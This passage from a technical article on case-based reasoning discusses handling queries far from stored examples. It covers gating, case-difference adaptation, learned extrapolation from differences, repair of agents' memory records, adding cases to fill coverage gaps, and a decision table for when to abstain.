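The researchers then added random noise to the test images, which moved them away from the stored ones. At one noise level, accuracy was 44% with the gate, 39% with retrieval alone and 32% with the model alone. The gate was still wrong more than half the time, but sending every image to the model would have lowered accuracy further. The researchers do not say how the gate estimated the two costs in this experiment. If it used the true labels of the test images, a system in use could not match these figures.

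Falling back to a learned model therefore helps only where that model is more accurate than retrieval, and the developer has to test this at the distance in question. *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark for predicting the properties of unfamiliar molecules, starts from the observation that learned models also perform poorly on this task.

Like any distance score, the trust weight cannot detect near neighbours with wrong labels. It also has no setting for scale. If every embedding has length 1, two embeddings that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 apart, which gives a weight of 0.14. If typical distances were 50, every weight would be practically zero, so the developer would have to rescale the distances first.

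### Adapting a stored answer

Suppose an estate agent's store holds sales of houses between 50 and 110 square metres, and the query is a house of 150. The closest case is a house of 110 square metres that sold for €320,000. The store also holds a house of 70 square metres that sold for €240,000. The step from 70 to 110 is as large as the step from 110 to 150, and it added €80,000 to the price. Applying the same change to the closest case gives:

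320,000 + (320,000 − 240,000) = 400,000

If €320,000 is the highest price in the store, plain kNN cannot predict more than that.

Researchers in case-based reasoning call this the case difference heuristic. *An Ensemble Approach to Adaptation-Guided Retrieval* (Jalali and Leake, 2014) describes it as a search for the pair of stored cases whose difference best matches the difference between the query and the retrieved case. The heuristic assumes that the difference in answers comes from the recorded difference in inputs, as *Learning and Applying Case Adaptation Rules for Classification* states explicitly. If the house of 110 square metres also had a sea view that nobody recorded, the rule would attribute the view's value to the extra floor space.

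Combining several pairs reduces this problem. On 506 housing records, Jalali and Leake compared methods that each used five retrieved cases. Plain kNN had an average error of 2.46. The error was 2.72 when the system chose cases by how well a stored pair matched the needed change and applied one such change to each case. Applying several changes to each of the nearest cases reduced the error to 2.10. It fell to 1.87 when the system still applied several changes but chose cases that had several well-matched changes available, even if other cases were more similar to the query. They used ordinary cross-validation, so most test records probably had close neighbours, and the results do not show how well adaptation works on inputs far from the stored examples.

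Stored answers are harder to adapt to queries far from the stored examples. In *Robust Adaptation, Machine Learning Driven Adaptation, and Their Implications in Case-Based Reasoning*, Ye notes that single adaptation rules do badly when a query is novel and the answer needs extensive changes. In *Supporting Case-Based Reasoning with Neural Networks*, Leake, Ye and Crandall (2021) instead used a neural network to predict the change in the answer, and found a benefit when they tested it specifically on novel queries.

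### Learning the effect of a difference

A fixed increase is only one possible rule for the house prices. Going from 70 to 110 square metres also raised the price by a third, and another rise of a third would give about €427,000 instead of €400,000. Other sales can show which rule fits better. For example, if going from 50 to 90 square metres also added €80,000, the fixed increase is more plausible.

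Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, trained a model to learn such rules from pairs of training examples. For each pair, the model receives one example, called the anchor, and the difference Δ between the two inputs. It then predicts the answer for the other example:

prediction = f₁(Δ) × g₁(anchor) + … + fₚ(Δ) × gₚ(anchor)

Neural networks compute the values of f and g. The proportional rule takes one product, where f is 4/3 for a step of 40 square metres and g is the anchor's price. The fixed increase takes the sum of two products, 1 × 320,000 + 40 × 2,000, where €2,000 is the price per additional square metre.

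For a new query, the system looks for an anchor whose difference from the query resembles a difference between two training examples. The anchor and the difference are then each similar to training data, even though their combination is new. Netanyahu and colleagues proved that the error on far queries is at most a constant times the training error, provided the training error is small enough, the true answers follow a formula of this kind, and the training pairs cover enough combinations.

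The method can handle a new input only if its difference from a stored example is similar to the differences between stored examples. The stored houses differ by at most 60 square metres, so the method can handle a house of 170 square metres but not one of 300, which is at least 190 square metres larger than any stored house. In a test with one input variable, predictions stayed accurate beyond the edge of the training range for a distance about equal to the range's width. The method extrapolated periodic functions well but was much less effective on polynomials.

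Netanyahu and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots and on predicting where to grasp an object. The test goals, object sizes or weights lay outside the training range. The table gives average errors.

| Task | Ordinary network | Ordinary network given anchor and difference | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the grasping point on mugs, bottles and teapots | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
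| Push an object to a goal | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Move a ball with a robotic hand | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |
| Strike a ball of unfamiliar weight | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |

Giving an ordinary network the anchor and the difference helped with pushing but not with the other three tasks, so most of the improvement came from the restricted formula. Results on the last two tasks varied widely between training runs and settings. On the easier task of reaching for a goal, a simple linear model did as well as the new method.

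Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) used the method in *Known Unknowns* to search for materials and molecules with exceptional properties. They held out the 5% of items with the highest values of each property. In one case, the model predicted the stiffness of a compound of osmium and nitrogen from that of a compound of iridium and nitrogen. In the matching training pair, ruthenium replaced rhodium, and these two elements are also neighbours in the periodic table.

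The table compares the method's average error with that of the best of three other models, for values inside the training range and above it.

| Property | Inside: best other model | Inside: differences | Above: best other model | Above: differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus, AFLOW data (GPa) | 8.0 | 13.1 | 59.3 | 47.4 |
| Bulk modulus, Materials Project data (GPa) | 10.2 | 19.4 | 57.8 | 45.8 |
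| Band gap, AFLOW data (eV) | 0.35 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 1.51 |
| Hydration free energy | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Binding to the enzyme BACE | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Above the training range, the method had the lowest error on 14 of 16 properties, but some of its leads were too small to be reliable. Inside the range, the best of the other models was more accurate on 15 of the 16. For the AFLOW data, Segal and colleagues report the best test score among several settings, which favours their method, though they found the settings made little difference.

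These results suggest using an ordinary model for familiar cases and one that predicts from differences for extreme cases, but a gate based on distance from the stored examples may not separate the two. Segal and colleagues defined "far" by the property's value, which is unknown before the prediction, and a material with a record-breaking value can have an ordinary-looking composition. They also caution that the theoretical guarantee may not fully apply to this kind of test.

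### Repairing an agent's record

An agent can also adapt a stored record by changing its actions before reusing them. Li and colleagues traced the failures of household agents to outdated commands in the agents' records and built MATE, a program that repairs the records after retrieval. It removes old instructions, lists each action with the situation before and after it, and replaces outdated commands using a fixed list of exact matches.

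With repaired records, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded on 81.3% of the tasks, about 9 percentage points more than without memory, and the 72-billion-parameter model succeeded on 93.3%, about 6 points more. Only the larger model's improvement was statistically significant. When MATE left the outdated commands in place, the smaller model succeeded on 51.5% of the tasks, well below its rate without memory.

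This repair is easier than adapting to a distant task, because the old and new commands have known equivalents. MATE leaves any action not on its list unchanged, so it cannot work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. It can also remove useful information. On a travel-planning test where both the planning and execution steps received the memory, the larger model met all the requirements in 11.3% of cases with full records and 6.4% with MATE's version.

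### Adding cases where the store has none

Adding new cases can bring the stored examples closer to later queries. In the earlier bias–variance example, five neighbours at a mean distance of 3 gave an upper limit of 36.2 on the expected squared error. Five new cases at a mean distance of 0.3 would lower that limit to (2 × 0.3)² + 0.2 = 0.56.

Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, define a case's coverage as the set of problems that a system can solve by retrieving and adapting that case. They call a case pivotal if no other stored case can solve its problem. An auxiliary case adds no coverage because another case covers all the same problems and more. Support cases come in groups with identical coverage, so keeping one case from each group preserves that coverage.

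Their property-valuation system had 50 cases: 20 pivotal, 5 auxiliary and 25 support cases in seven groups. The 20 pivotal cases plus one from each support group, 27 in total, therefore gave the same coverage as all 50. In another test, the system learned new cases while solving 160 problems but could keep only 75 cases. It could still solve every problem when it deleted redundant cases first, but only 86% when it deleted cases at random and 80% when it deleted those that did least to speed up its work.

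*Remembering to Add* uses the same idea to choose which examples to add to the store. Suppose 60 of the bank's last 1,000 applications came from farms, and it has no files on farms. A farm file that covers 20 of these applications adds more coverage than 100 café files that cover only applications the store can already handle. The café files might still make the answers for cafés less noisy.

Smyth and Keane estimate coverage by treating the stored cases as a sample of future problems. This method cannot reveal gaps, because a gap contains no stored cases. Leake and Wilson (2000), in *Remembering Why to Remember*, also warn that coverage can be a poor guide to performance when some problems are much more common than others. To find gaps, the developer needs a log of actual queries, especially the refused ones. If a person answers a refused query correctly, the system can store the answer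 as a new case.

Adding new cases comes too late for the query that revealed the gap, and each case needs a correct answer. The bank may wait years to learn whether a new kind of borrower repays. Storing every case also slows the search and lets errors spread, as happened with agents that copied their own mistakes. Stocker (2026), in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, built an agent that applies five quality checks before it stores a case. On one task, the agent's accuracy was 81.5% with its case memory and 81.0% without it, but on a second task the agent improved more without the memory. Each result comes from only four runs, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks.

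### Choosing a response

To choose among these responses, the developer runs retrieval, the learned model and adaptation on the same labelled queries and compares their error rates at each distance. In the table, the cost of an error is "low" if multiplying it by the chosen method's error rate gives less than the cost of asking a person, and "high" otherwise. The satellite operator belongs in the last row because the bank has neither a tested model for such loans nor a pair of files that differ in a similar way.

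| Distance from the store | Learned model's tested accuracy at that distance | Cost of an error | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | No better than retrieval | Low | Answer from retrieval |
| Near | Better than retrieval | Low | Use the learned model |
| Near | Any | High | Check that the retrieved item fits the query, and abstain if the remaining risk is still too high |
| Far | Better than retrieval and adaptation | Low | Use the learned model |
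| Far | Better than retrieval and adaptation | High | Abstain, and offer the model's answer to the person as a suggestion |
| Far, but the difference from a stored case is familiar | Worse than adaptation | Low | Adapt the stored case |
| Far, but the difference from a stored case is familiar | Worse than adaptation | High | Abstain, and offer the adapted answer as a suggestion |
| Far, and the difference is unfamiliar | Poor or untested | Any | Abstain, and add cases if such queries keep arriving |
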